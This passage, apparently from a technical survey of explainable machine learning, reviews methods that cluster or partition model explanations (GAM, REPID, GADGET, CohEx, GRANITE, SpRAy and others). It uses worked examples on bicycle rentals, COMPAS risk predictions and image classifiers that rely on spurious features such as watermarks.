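*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Youngmann and colleagues, 2025) describes ExDIs, which also looks for a factor contributing to the difference. ExDIs first lists all sufficiently large groups defined by attributes that people can't change, such as age and ethnicity. Within each group, it looks for a changeable factor whose estimated causal effect differs most between the two populations. It then selects a few results whose groups have limited overlap.

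In a survey of software workers, for example, data and business analysts earned $106,000 on average and back-end developers $96,000. Among White respondents aged 25 to 34, ExDIs estimated that six to eight years of professional coding experience raised analysts' pay by $44,058 but developers' by only $10,552. This experience had no statistically significant effect across the whole survey. ExDIs can also find groups in which a difference reverses. In a US health survey, males were less likely than others to feel nervous often (37% compared with 45%), but among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had advised exercise, males were more likely to (47% compared with 43%).

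Comparing effects resembles measuring the credit part of an attribution gap, because it tests whether the same factor counts differently for two populations. But ExDIs estimates effects on real outcomes, and its estimates depend on a causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which others) that the analyst must supply. When Blau and colleagues replaced their graphs with ones from two automatic methods, the scores varied more, though ExDIs mostly selected similar explanations. All the effects they report within groups are significant at the 5% level, but this is less convincing after a search through an average of 184 groups. Xu and Vreeken treat the groups that DIFFSUB finds as hypotheses that need confirmation from other data or from experts.

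## How can groups be drawn from the model's own behaviour?

The search for feature importance disparity only considers groups that protected attributes can define. But a model may also behave differently between other groups, such as working days and weekends, and an average over both mixes cases that the model handles differently. Other methods find where the explanations change and set the group boundaries there.

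### Aggregation bias

Herbinger and colleagues use a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals to illustrate aggregation bias, in which an average explanation fails to describe many of the cases behind it. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the model's prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. The ICE curves for hour of day peak at the morning and evening rush hours on working days but in the afternoon on other days, so the partial dependence curve blends the two patterns and matches neither.

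Suppose the model predicts 400 rentals at 8 am and 300 at 2 pm on each of a week's five working days, and 100 at 8 am and 350 at 2 pm on each of the other two days. Its prediction falls by 100 between the two times on working days and rises by 250 on the other days. These changes cancel out in the weekly average, which is about 314 at both times.

The average misleads here because the hour interacts with the type of day, so the individual curves have different shapes. Without interactions, the score would be g(hour) + h(other features). Changing the other features would then only move a curve up or down, and the average curve would show the hour's effect correctly for every case. An average attribution can also hide differences that come only from the members' feature values, but curves avoid this because they compare cases at the same value of the feature.

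Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *Effector*, used a software package of the same name to measure how much detail is lost by averaging each feature's effect. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in a neural network's rental predictions. Using separate curves for different regions of the data, such as working and non-working days, raised this to 90.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from splitting the curve for the hour.

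### Clustering the explanations

One way to find such groups is to cluster the explanations, so that cases with similar attributions end up together. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, introduced a method of this kind called Global Attribution Mapping (GAM):

1. Compute a local explanation for every case, drop the signs, and divide each attribution by the total for its case. Each feature then has a percentage share.
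2. Measure the distance between every two explanations by comparing how they rank the features.
3. Pick K explanations at random as centres and assign every case to the nearest one.
4. In each cluster, make the member with the smallest total distance to the others the new centre. Reassign the cases and repeat until the clusters settle.

The result is K real explanations, each with a count of the cases it represents. The analyst chooses K, usually using the silhouette score, which is high when cases are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

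One of GAM's two distances is a weighted version of Kendall's tau. Write πᵢ and σᵢ for the shares of feature i in two explanations. The distance is

$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \sum_{(i,j)} w_i\,w_j, \qquad w_i = \pi_i\,\sigma_i$$

where the sum runs over the pairs of features that the two explanations rank in opposite orders. The aim is to penalise a reversal more if the features matter more. But the formula has odd consequences. Two explanations with the same order have a distance of zero, even if one gives the top feature 99% and the other 51%. And if one explanation gives two features 93% and 7% while another gives them 5% and 95%, the distance is only 0.003, compared with 0.058 for the much milder disagreement between 60–40 and 40–60. This is because a feature's weight is small if its share is small in either explanation. The alternative, based on Spearman's rank correlation, multiplies the same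 weights by squared differences in rank and has the same problem to a lesser degree.

GAM still worked well on simple data. Ibrahim and colleagues simulated two equally large groups, one in which only feature A predicted the class and one in which only feature B did. They trained a neural network that was right 99% of the time and explained 2,000 of its predictions with LIME. GAM sorted these explanations into clusters of 953 and 1,047. Feature A had 93% of the importance in the centre of one cluster, and feature B had 95% in the other. When they made the first group three quarters of the data, its cluster contained 72% of the cases.

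The cluster sizes depended heavily on the explanation method, however. With integrated gradients and a baseline chosen to give a neutral prediction, the clusters in the balanced data had 610 and 1,390 cases instead of about 1,000 each. Other baselines gave very different sizes. An analyst therefore needs to check whether another explanation method gives a similar result before treating a cluster's size as the share of people for whom the model relies on a feature.

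Clusters may also add little to what the predictions already show. On a dataset of iris flowers, GAM found three well-separated clusters, but they matched the three predicted species almost exactly. On a dataset of mushrooms, the three clusters shared most of their top ten features and differed mainly in whether spore colour or odour ranked first. K-medoids, the algorithm behind steps 3 and 4, returns K clusters whether or not the model has K distinct ways of making predictions.

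Ibrahim and colleagues also ran two user studies. In one, they trained a network to make credit decisions from seven useful features and three columns of random noise. They hid the feature names, showed GAM's results as a bar chart to 55 online workers and asked them to remove the three least important features. The workers chose the noise features 94% of the time. This shows that people can read the chart, but not that the groups helped them. In the other study, 55 credit modelling practitioners compared GAM with SP-LIME, an older method that selects a small set of varied explanations without showing how many cases each represents. The practitioners split almost equally between preferring GAM, preferring SP-LIME and having no preference.

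Because GAM drops the signs, it can combine cases in which a feature has opposite effects. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) keeps the signs. In simulated data, clustering the SHAP values split one class into two subgroups, one with positive values for one feature and negative values for another, and one with the reverse. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) finds consistent subgroups of this kind across three different classifiers in another simulation. Two of the clusters received similar predictions for different reasons, so comparing predictions alone would not have separated them. Researchers also cluster image heatmaps, and the interactive tool SUBPLEX lets analysts explore clusters of explanations.

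### From clusters to rules

A cluster is only useful if an analyst can tell who is in it, so *VINE* (Britton, 2019) adds a short description to each one. VINE takes one feature at a time and clusters individual curves with similar slopes. For each cluster, it finds the single-condition rule, such as "not a working day", that best separates the members from everyone else. It then merges clusters whose rules are nearly the same. The analyst sees the average curve for all cases along with the exceptions, such as temperature raising rentals at weekends but mattering less on weekdays.

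In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) point out drawbacks of describing clusters after forming them. The analyst must choose the number of clusters, and because VINE finds each rule separately, the rules can overlap. In a simulation with two interactions, VINE worked well with two clusters. When it started with five clusters and merged them into three, two of the final groups still mixed curves of clearly different shapes.

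Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) also object in *CohEx* that very different cases can have similar explanations by coincidence, and VINE would put them in the same cluster. For example, temperature might add 50 rentals to the prediction for both a mild Sunday in winter and a summer evening after work. No simple description would cover these two cases and leave out the ones in between.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, defend grouping cases by feature importance even when the cases have very different features. Their method, R-LOCO, trains one model on all the features and then one more for each feature, leaving that feature out. A feature's importance for a case is how much worse the prediction becomes without it. R-LOCO clusters the cases by these importance scores and explains each case by its cluster's average. Amoukou and Brunel argue that such clusters reflect the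 model's behaviour better than clusters of cases with similar features. This makes sense if the aim is to explain individual predictions more reliably, because averaging over many cases reduces noise. Grouping dissimilar cases is a more serious problem when comparing groups of people, because an analyst needs to know whom each group contains. R-LOCO itself depends on some link between clusters and features, because it assigns a new case to a cluster by how similar its features are to those of the cluster's members.

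Clusters can also be accidents of one fitted model. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) repeats the fitting after adding small random changes to the outcomes, then combines the clusterings so that only groups that keep reappearing remain. This method gave three groups when applied to the fuel economy of 157 cars. The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, and engine displacement helped predict it among the most efficient.

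### Splitting the data with a tree

REPID avoids overlapping rules by using the rules of a decision tree to form the groups. The tree divides the data in two by a condition on one feature, then divides each part again. Every case falls into exactly one final region, and the conditions leading to that region describe it.

An ordinary decision tree looks for splits that make the outcomes on each side more alike. REPID looks for splits that make the individual curves more alike. First, it centres each curve by subtracting the curve's own average, which leaves only its shape. It then adds up the squared distances between the curves and their regional average. In the bicycle example, the centred curves run from +50 at 8 am to −50 at 2 pm on the five working days, and from −125 to +125 on the other two. The average curve is zero at both times, so the total is

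$$2 \times (5 \times 50^2 + 2 \times 125^2) = 87{,}500$$

Separating working days from other days reduces the total to zero because all the curves within each region are the same. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this total depends only on interactions between the chosen feature and the others. An effect that is the same for everyone cancels out because it appears in every curve and in the average.

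REPID explains one feature at a time, so the regions for the hour may differ from those for temperature, and an analyst with ten features could end up with ten sets of groups. GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), which Herbinger and colleagues developed from REPID, looks for one set of regions that works for several features at once.

### How GADGET chooses its regions

Write hⱼ(v, i) for the effect of feature j on case i at the value v. In the simplest version of GADGET, this is the height of the case's centred curve. Write h̄ⱼ(v, A) for the average of these effects in region A. The heterogeneity of feature j in the region is

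$$R_j(A) = \sum_v \sum_{i \in A} \bigl[h_j(v,i) - \bar h_j(v,A)\bigr]^2$$

For each possible split, GADGET adds up the heterogeneity on both sides for all the features of interest, a set called S:

$$\sum_{j \in S} \bigl[R_j(A_{\text{left}}) + R_j(A_{\text{right}})\bigr]$$

The algorithm chooses the split that leaves the least total heterogeneity, then repeats the search inside each new region. It stops when the tree reaches a maximum depth, the regions become too small, or another split would improve the result too little. The share of the original heterogeneity that the splits remove, a version of R², measures how well the regional averages describe individual cases. If the analyst allows splits on every feature involved in an interaction, enough splits will remove all the heterogeneity, but the regions may be too numerous to be useful.

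GADGET also works with SHAP values. A feature's effect on a case is then its SHAP value, and the average effect is a smooth curve fitted through the SHAP values of all cases in the region. This version looks for regions in which the same feature value receives about the same credit in every case.

SHAP divides an interaction equally among the features involved, so each feature gets only a third of an interaction among three features and a quarter of one among four. GADGET can therefore easily miss complicated interactions unless it recomputes the SHAP values in every new region. In a region with only working days, for example, an interaction among the hour, temperature and type of day involves only the hour and temperature. Herbinger and colleagues tested this on simulated data with interactions among up to four features. For a model built from decision trees, GADGET went beyond the first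 split in 87% of runs when it recomputed the values, but in only 10% when it did not.

Correlated features can cause the search to split on the wrong feature. Individual curves include predictions for unrealistic combinations of values, where a model's output may be erratic. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 between two features, GADGET based on a neural network's individual curves chose the wrong feature for the first split in 30% of runs. The SHAP version chose wrongly in 3% of runs, and a version based on accumulated local effects, which uses only small changes around the real data, did so in none.

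### Which features interact at all?

A search for the best split will usually find one, even if the differences between curves are only noise. PINT (permutation-based interaction detection) selects features for GADGET by checking whether their heterogeneity is larger than noise would produce:

1. Measure the heterogeneity of each feature in the original model.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases, retrain the model and measure the heterogeneity again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
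3. Keep a feature if its original heterogeneity is higher than in about 95% of the retrained models.

Shuffling removes every real link between the features and the outcome but keeps the correlations among the features. Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test, because a model without interactions could still have ordinary effects, which shuffling also removes. In 1,000 simulations with a pure-noise outcome, PINT selected each feature about 5% of the time, as intended. When two features did interact, it selected the others less often as the interaction grew stronger. The error rate can exceed 5% if features are strongly dependent and a false interaction is easier to learn than the real one.

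Feature selection can change the groups. In another simulation, x₁ and x₂ interacted, x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂, and x₄ was irrelevant. PINT rejected x₃ and x₄ every time. Without PINT, GADGET also split on x₃ and sometimes on x₄, and an analyst could have mistaken the results for groups that the model treats differently. PINT also makes larger datasets manageable. For a spam filter with 57 features, a first check for heterogeneity left 30 features and PINT left 12. GADGET then found five regions that removed 67% of the heterogeneity in these 12 features.

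However, PINT can miss a feature that is useful for defining groups. On the bicycle data, it selected only the hour and the type of day, and splitting by type of day removed 88% of their heterogeneity. When Herbinger and colleagues also allowed splits on temperature, GADGET divided the working days by temperature, which reduced the hour's heterogeneity by a further 15% but temperature's own by only 3%. A feature can therefore strongly influence another feature's effect even when its own effect varies little.

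### Four regions in the COMPAS data

Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to 3,373 African American and white defendants from the COMPAS records. Their classifier, a support vector machine, predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, had rated a defendant as high or low risk for violent reoffending, not whether the defendant went on to reoffend. Its features were age, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony, ethnicity and gender.

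PINT selected all five features. GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then split each part by the number of prior crimes. Dividing the defendants into these four regions removed 86% of the interaction-related heterogeneity. Among defendants with few prior crimes, the predicted risk was high at about age 20 and fell quickly to a low level by 32, but among those with more than four, it fell slowly with age. A single average curve for age would have hidden this difference.

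Across all defendants, the average predicted risk was slightly higher for African American than for white defendants, and for women than for men. These differences were small among older defendants with few prior crimes and among younger ones with many. They were largest among people over 32 with more prior crimes and people under 32 with fewer. The search in the previous section could not have found these groups, because the number of prior crimes isn't a protected attribute.

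Partial dependence changes a defendant's ethnicity or gender and keeps the other features fixed, so the differences reflect how this classifier uses those two features, not the groups' ages or criminal records. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a bias from the ratings. The scale of the predictions could also contribute to the pattern. Predicted risks are mostly low for older defendants with few prior crimes and high for younger ones with many, so they are probably closer to the middle in the other two regions. If the score is a probability, a constant effect in log-odds would look largest there. Repeating the analysis in log-odds would show how much of the pattern remains.

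The regions describe one classifier, and another equally accurate classifier might have different regions. Herbinger and colleagues note that every explanation method has this problem. They also emphasise that the results do not show how the commercial tool itself works.

### Recomputing attributions inside each group

Even if a group is well chosen, its members' attributions may reflect how the model behaves outside the group. Suppose a model's score is the income index for city applicants and the education index for rural applicants. Half of the applicants live in each area, both indexes average zero, and income, education and location are independent. The score of a city applicant with an education index of 4 doesn't depend on education, yet education gets a SHAP value of +1. This is because SHAP averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be revealed, and in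 half of them education is revealed before location. Amoukou and Brunel prove that this can occur in any model that applies different linear rules in different regions, which includes many neural networks.

CohEx, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, prevents most of this by using only a group's own members to explain its cases. In the example, a reference population of city applicants gives education a SHAP value of zero. But the groups depend on the attributions and the attributions now depend on the groups, so CohEx alternates between them:

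1. Pick some cases at random as centres, and assign every case to the centre with the most similar features.
2. Recompute each case's attributions from the data in its own group, and average them.
3. Add or remove centres so that the attributions within each group become more alike.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is no further improvement, then start again from new random centres and keep the best result.

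Each group consists of cases near the same centre, so unlike in VINE, groups can't overlap or combine distant parts of the data. But groups defined by closeness to a centre are harder to interpret than groups defined by GADGET's rules.

Meng and colleagues judge groupings by five criteria. There should be few groups, they should not overlap, and the members' explanations should be close to their group's average. The fourth criterion, locality, requires that a group's explanation not depend on what the model does outside the group. To test it, they replace some of the model's outputs outside the group with random values and measure how much the group's explanation changes. The fifth, stability, requires that repeated runs produce the same groups and that adding one case to a group barely change its explanation.

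One study compared four methods on a model of bicycle rentals, using SHAP values and about four groups per method. It adapted REPID to use SHAP values instead of individual curves. The "one-pass" method clusters the cases as CohEx does but never recomputes the attributions.

| Method | Spread within groups | Locality error | Stability of the groups | Change after adding a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
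| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% | 3.08 |
| REPID, adapted | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% | 2.11 |
| One-pass | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% | 2.60 |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.10 |

Lower values are better for every measure except stability. CohEx has a locality error of 0.50, about a fifth of REPID's 2.53, but its groups are less stable. Stability is the adjusted Rand index between runs, which is 100% for identical groupings and about 0% for unrelated ones. REPID returns the same groups every time, while CohEx scores 44%, which means that its groupings agree far more than by chance but still differ considerably. An analyst who reports a gap between two of CohEx's groups might not find the same groups on the next run.

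The one-pass method is about as unstable as CohEx, so the instability comes mainly from the random search for centres, while the improvement in locality comes from recomputing the attributions. Attributions can also be recomputed without random starts. GADGET's SHAP version does this inside regions found by a tree search, but Meng and colleagues did not include this version in their comparison.

Their other experiments show a similar trade-off. On images of handwritten digits, CohEx had the lowest locality error but a stability of 33%, against 100% for REPID. In a simulation of patients whose risk depended on age and family history, only CohEx found a region where family history mattered more than age. LIME initially gave age the larger attribution for almost every patient, so methods that did not recompute the attributions could not find such a region. In this simulation, stability was only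 47% for REPID and 41% for CohEx. LIME draws random samples for each explanation, which may be why even REPID's tree changed from run to run.

Recomputing the attributions makes groups harder to compare. Signed SHAP values average to zero when a group serves as its own reference population, so CohEx needs absolute values to produce informative averages from SHAP. Features that define the groups also lose their attributions. In the earlier disease model, patients with both fever and cough score 80 and everyone else scores 0. Among patients with a fever, the average is 40, so a patient who also coughs gets +40 for the cough and 0 for the fever. The fever's effect appears only in the difference between the groups' average scores, which are 40 with a fever and 0 without.

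### Regions where explanation methods agree

The same disease model shows how regions can remove disagreements between explanation methods. For a patient with both symptoms, a method that considers each feature alone gives the cough 20 points, a method that removes the feature from the complete case gives it 40, and SHAP gives it the average, 30. Within the group of patients who have a fever, all three methods give the cough 40 points, because no interaction between cough and fever is left.

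*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreement between two explanation methods to choose groups. It grows a tree like GADGET's, but each split minimises that disagreement inside the resulting regions. The paper proves that two methods that fill in unknown features in the same way can disagree only because of interactions. VINE, REPID, GADGET and CohEx all reduce this kind of disagreement, and the paper treats them as special cases.

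Methods can also disagree because features are correlated. Some methods, like conditional SHAP, average over realistic combinations of feature values, while others, like interventional SHAP, average over all combinations. GRANITE can reduce this disagreement by finding regions where the features are nearly independent. In the paper's example, one feature is centred on +1 or −1 depending on a second feature. The two approaches give different explanations over all the data, but the same explanation once the second feature is fixed.

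Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on the bicycle data with boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They chose the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on test data. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained, as a range across the three models.

| Disagreement | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on predictions, with or without interactions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
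| Importance for accuracy, with or without interactions | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Effect on predictions, with realistic or all combinations | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Importance for accuracy, with realistic or all combinations | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

A few regions therefore removed most of the disagreement for every model. But the bicycle data suit the method, because the effect of the hour changes abruptly between working days and other days. Herbinger and colleagues expect effects that change gradually to need many regions. An analyst can reduce the number by leaving interactions between two features in place and removing only the more complicated ones. Here, this gave a single split by type of day, with a separate picture for each side showing how hour and temperature interact. The experiments also reduced only one source of disagreement at a time, and removing both could take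 many more splits. Memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, so Herbinger and colleagues used 1,000 cases to illustrate the regions.

Two methods can agree on every explanation and still give results that aren't comparable between groups. In the earlier income example, a classifier gives 1 to people with high incomes and 0 to everyone else, and 80% of men and 20% of women have high incomes. Conditional and interventional SHAP disagree about how much credit to give income, but they agree if an analyst splits the data by sex and explains each person against others of the same sex. Both methods then give income a value of 0.2 for a high-earning man and 0.8 for a high-earning woman, although the classifier treats them identically. The values differ because the reference populations differ. Comparing men with women inside one region, such as people in the same occupation, avoids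 this problem as long as both are explained against everyone in that region.

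## How does grouping explanations expose spurious features?

Clusters of similar explanations can also reveal that a classifier gets the right answer by relying on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the available data but has no valid connection to it. An example is a website's watermark that appears mostly on pictures of horses. Researchers call a classifier that relies on such a feature a Clever Hans, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was actually reading the examiner's body language.

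### Why accuracy and spot checks miss spurious features

Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works in one also works in the other. Delzer and Bender (2026) measured how misleading the resulting test scores can be in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained image classifiers on five small datasets, each with a spurious feature that matched the label in most images. In the tissue dataset, for example, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from another, and the two hospitals' images have different colour casts.

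| Task | Spurious feature | Ordinary accuracy | Average over four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | Sex | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Growing or primordial ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

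Ordinary accuracy comes from validation data with the same bias as the training data. The last two columns come from separate test data, divided into four groups by class and spurious feature. The tissue classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 99%, but it did little better than guessing when all four groups counted equally.

Reading individual explanations can fail too, because they look reasonable for every image that lacks the spurious feature. A small random sample will usually miss a rare feature, just as it would miss the bright minority students in Dwork's example. Even if the sample includes an affected image, the analyst still has to notice that something is odd.

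Looking for unusual images doesn't help much either. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a training set. They then applied an existing method that searches a network's internal activations for outliers. It identified the altered pictures no better than chance (AUC about 0.5). When they instead put the patch on a tenth of all pictures and labelled these as aeroplanes, the AUC was 1.0. The method can detect a frog labelled as an aeroplane because it differs from the other pictures in that class, but a real aeroplane with a patch doesn't differ enough.

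### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed a method for finding such features called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It clusters heatmaps, which are pictures of the attribution of each pixel:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
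2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 cells, by adding up the attributions in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and use the links to find clusters (spectral clustering).
4. Estimate the number of well-separated clusters and look at some images from each.

Shrinking the heatmaps makes images of different shapes comparable and speeds up the clustering. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

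For the clustering, write w_ij = 1 if heatmap i is among the nearest neighbours of heatmap j or the other way round, and 0 if not. Then

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}, \qquad L = D - W$$

where W is the table of links and D is a matrix with the numbers of links dᵢ on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L show how the heatmaps divide into groups. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which raise some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. The analyst therefore looks for an eigengap, a sudden jump from small eigenvalues to larger ones.

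Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with every heatmap linked to the others in its group and to none in the other group. The eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian L are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two clusters. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one zero remains, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still suggests two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which lets an analyst compare classes of different sizes.

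### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image. Both recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier, so there was no reason to suspect either one from its score.

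The older classifier's heatmaps for horses formed four clusters. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two highlighted a source tag, a small copyright notice from a website with horse pictures. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse images. It produced two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, probably because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position. The neural network's heatmaps formed only one cluster. The photographs also formed only one, so clustering them would not have exposed the tag.

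Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from looking at individual heatmaps, so this result only shows that SpRAy can recover a known problem. SpRAy also revealed a problem with aeroplanes that they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepts only square images, so they had extended other images by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and one cluster of heatmaps showed that the network used it to recognise them. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which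 confirmed the finding.

### Averaging heatmaps over known groups

If a spurious feature stays in one place, averaging the heatmaps can reveal it without clustering. The older classifier's average heatmap for horses was brightest at the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where the tag usually is. For boats it was brightest at the bottom, where there is usually water. The neural network's averages were brightest near the centre.

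Lapuschkin and colleagues also divided the average positive attribution per pixel outside the object by the average inside it. This ratio was much lower for the neural network in most classes. Chairs, sofas and dining tables were among the exceptions. They often appear in the same pictures, so features of one help to predict another.

The groups can also be hospitals. Delzer and Bender describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on markers in the images. Both the markers and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals. If a hospital's marker is always in the same corner, it should show up in that hospital's average heatmap. A colour cast is harder to detect this way because it covers the same pixels as the tissue.

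Grouping explanations by time can show when a model starts to rely on something. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and saved 200 snapshots of each during training. Attribution to the ball rose first, then attribution to the paddle. After about 40 to 50 rounds of training, attribution also rose for tunnels at the sides of the wall, which let the ball bounce around behind the bricks and score many points. The researchers explained the same game frames at every stage, so the changes came from the networks and not from the data. If explanations were instead compared between one month's patients and the next month's, a difference could come from a change in the data.

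### From 20 classes to 1,000

Inspecting eigenvalues by hand is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in the ImageNet photograph collection. Anders and colleagues therefore gave each class a separability score, which is high when its clusters are far apart relative to the spread within them. They averaged the score over several ways of clustering and inspected the highest-scoring classes first.

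Grouping the explanations produced several suspicious clusters. Some pictures of garbage trucks had the same watermark. Some pictures of stoles, a type of shawl, showed mannequins, and much of the attribution was on their heads. The laptop class had a high score because it contained many near-copies of one picture.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a suspicious feature. In the other two sets, the score predicted suspicious features hardly better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had them. The researchers decided what counted as suspicious, so these results depend partly on their judgement.

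They also ran a test with a known answer. They made ten versions of a dataset of handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the images of one digit in each version. After training a network on each version, they coloured all the test images to see how far the network relied on colour. The separability score mostly agreed with this test, with two exceptions. It was close to zero for the digit 8, although colour often misled the network, and high for the digit 1, although colour caused relatively little confusion.

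A distinct cluster can also be valid. In the swimming trunks class, the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of trunks. Only the third suggested a shortcut, because its pictures showed men's upper bodies.

### Separating features within an image

SpRAy assigns each image to one cluster, but a classifier may use several features of the same image. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, instead divide each explanation into parts. Their method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), looks at the activations in one layer of a network. It searches for a few subspaces, or combinations of activations, that each capture a different pattern and contribute strongly to the score. The contribution of subspace k is

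$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

Here a lists the activations, c describes how strongly the score responds to each one, and U_k selects the subspace. The contributions of all subspaces add up, at least approximately, to the score, and each subspace has its own heatmap. For a picture of a basketball game, the four heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

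Chormai and colleagues tested DRSA on ImageNet's carton class, where some pictures have a Chinese-character watermark. One of DRSA's four subspaces mainly captured the watermark. That subspace's contribution distinguished pictures with the watermark from those without it with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy clusters. This is a modest advantage on a single known case. Chormai and colleagues expect a larger one when a spurious feature appears in different places, where DRSA would also avoid splitting the feature into several clusters, as happened with the horse tag.

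### A harder test for SpRAy

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify which of the four groups in their datasets each image belonged to. They used two versions of each dataset except the follicles, for nine in total. In eight of these, the smallest groups had only ten images.

SpRAy gave usable labels for all four groups in five of the nine cases. The labels were nearly perfect for the squares, where the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. But in one version of the smiling dataset, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling people in the group with an opaque watermark, and only 6 belonged there. For hair colour, where the spurious feature was sex, neither version produced usable labels.

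The poor result for smiling surprised Delzer and Bender, since SpRAy's best-known success also involved a watermark. The difference may be that the tag on the horse pictures was either present or absent, while their watermark appeared on every picture with varying opacity. Ten varied pictures may also be too few to form a recognisable pattern.

SpRAy also needed a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the results and marked the clusters by hand. They also had to try many settings, the most important of which was the network layer from which they took the attributions. A middle layer worked best for the squares, and layers near the end usually did for the other datasets. They could recognise a good result because they knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge would get the same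 result.

Sometimes the clusters reflected a different feature. Some tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and all of these images showed healthy tissue. In the hair colour dataset, the clusters often followed the colour of the background. These clusters counted as failures in the experiment because they gave the wrong labels, but they would help someone search for unknown spurious features. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the classifiers relied on the black bar or the background colour.

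### Grouping by errors

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature tends to misclassify examples where that feature doesn't match the class, so its errors can help identify them. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use this idea in a method called neural classification trees. After a first round of training, the method divides each class into an easy branch of correctly classified images and a hard branch of misclassified ones. It then trains a separate output for each branch, so the prediction for a new image includes both a class and a branch.

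Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in a share ρ of cases, and the classifier follows this feature in all but a share ε of cases. The share of its errors that are exceptions, meaning cases where the feature and the label don't match, is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, exceptions make up 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. The method works less well if the exceptions are easy to learn, because the classifier then gets them right.

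One dataset, Waterbirds, has birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The hard branch for land birds contained 82% of the land birds on water. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, the hard branch for blond people contained 73% of the blond men. For harmless skin lesions, the spurious feature was a coloured patch next to the lesion, and the hard branch contained only 47% of the lesions without a patch.

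A branch can contain most of the exceptions and still consist mainly of other cases. The celebrity training data has 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, and about a quarter of the blond women fell outside their easy branch. If these rates hold in the training data and half of those women are in the hard branch, the women in that branch would outnumber the men by almost three to one. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when groups differ greatly in size.

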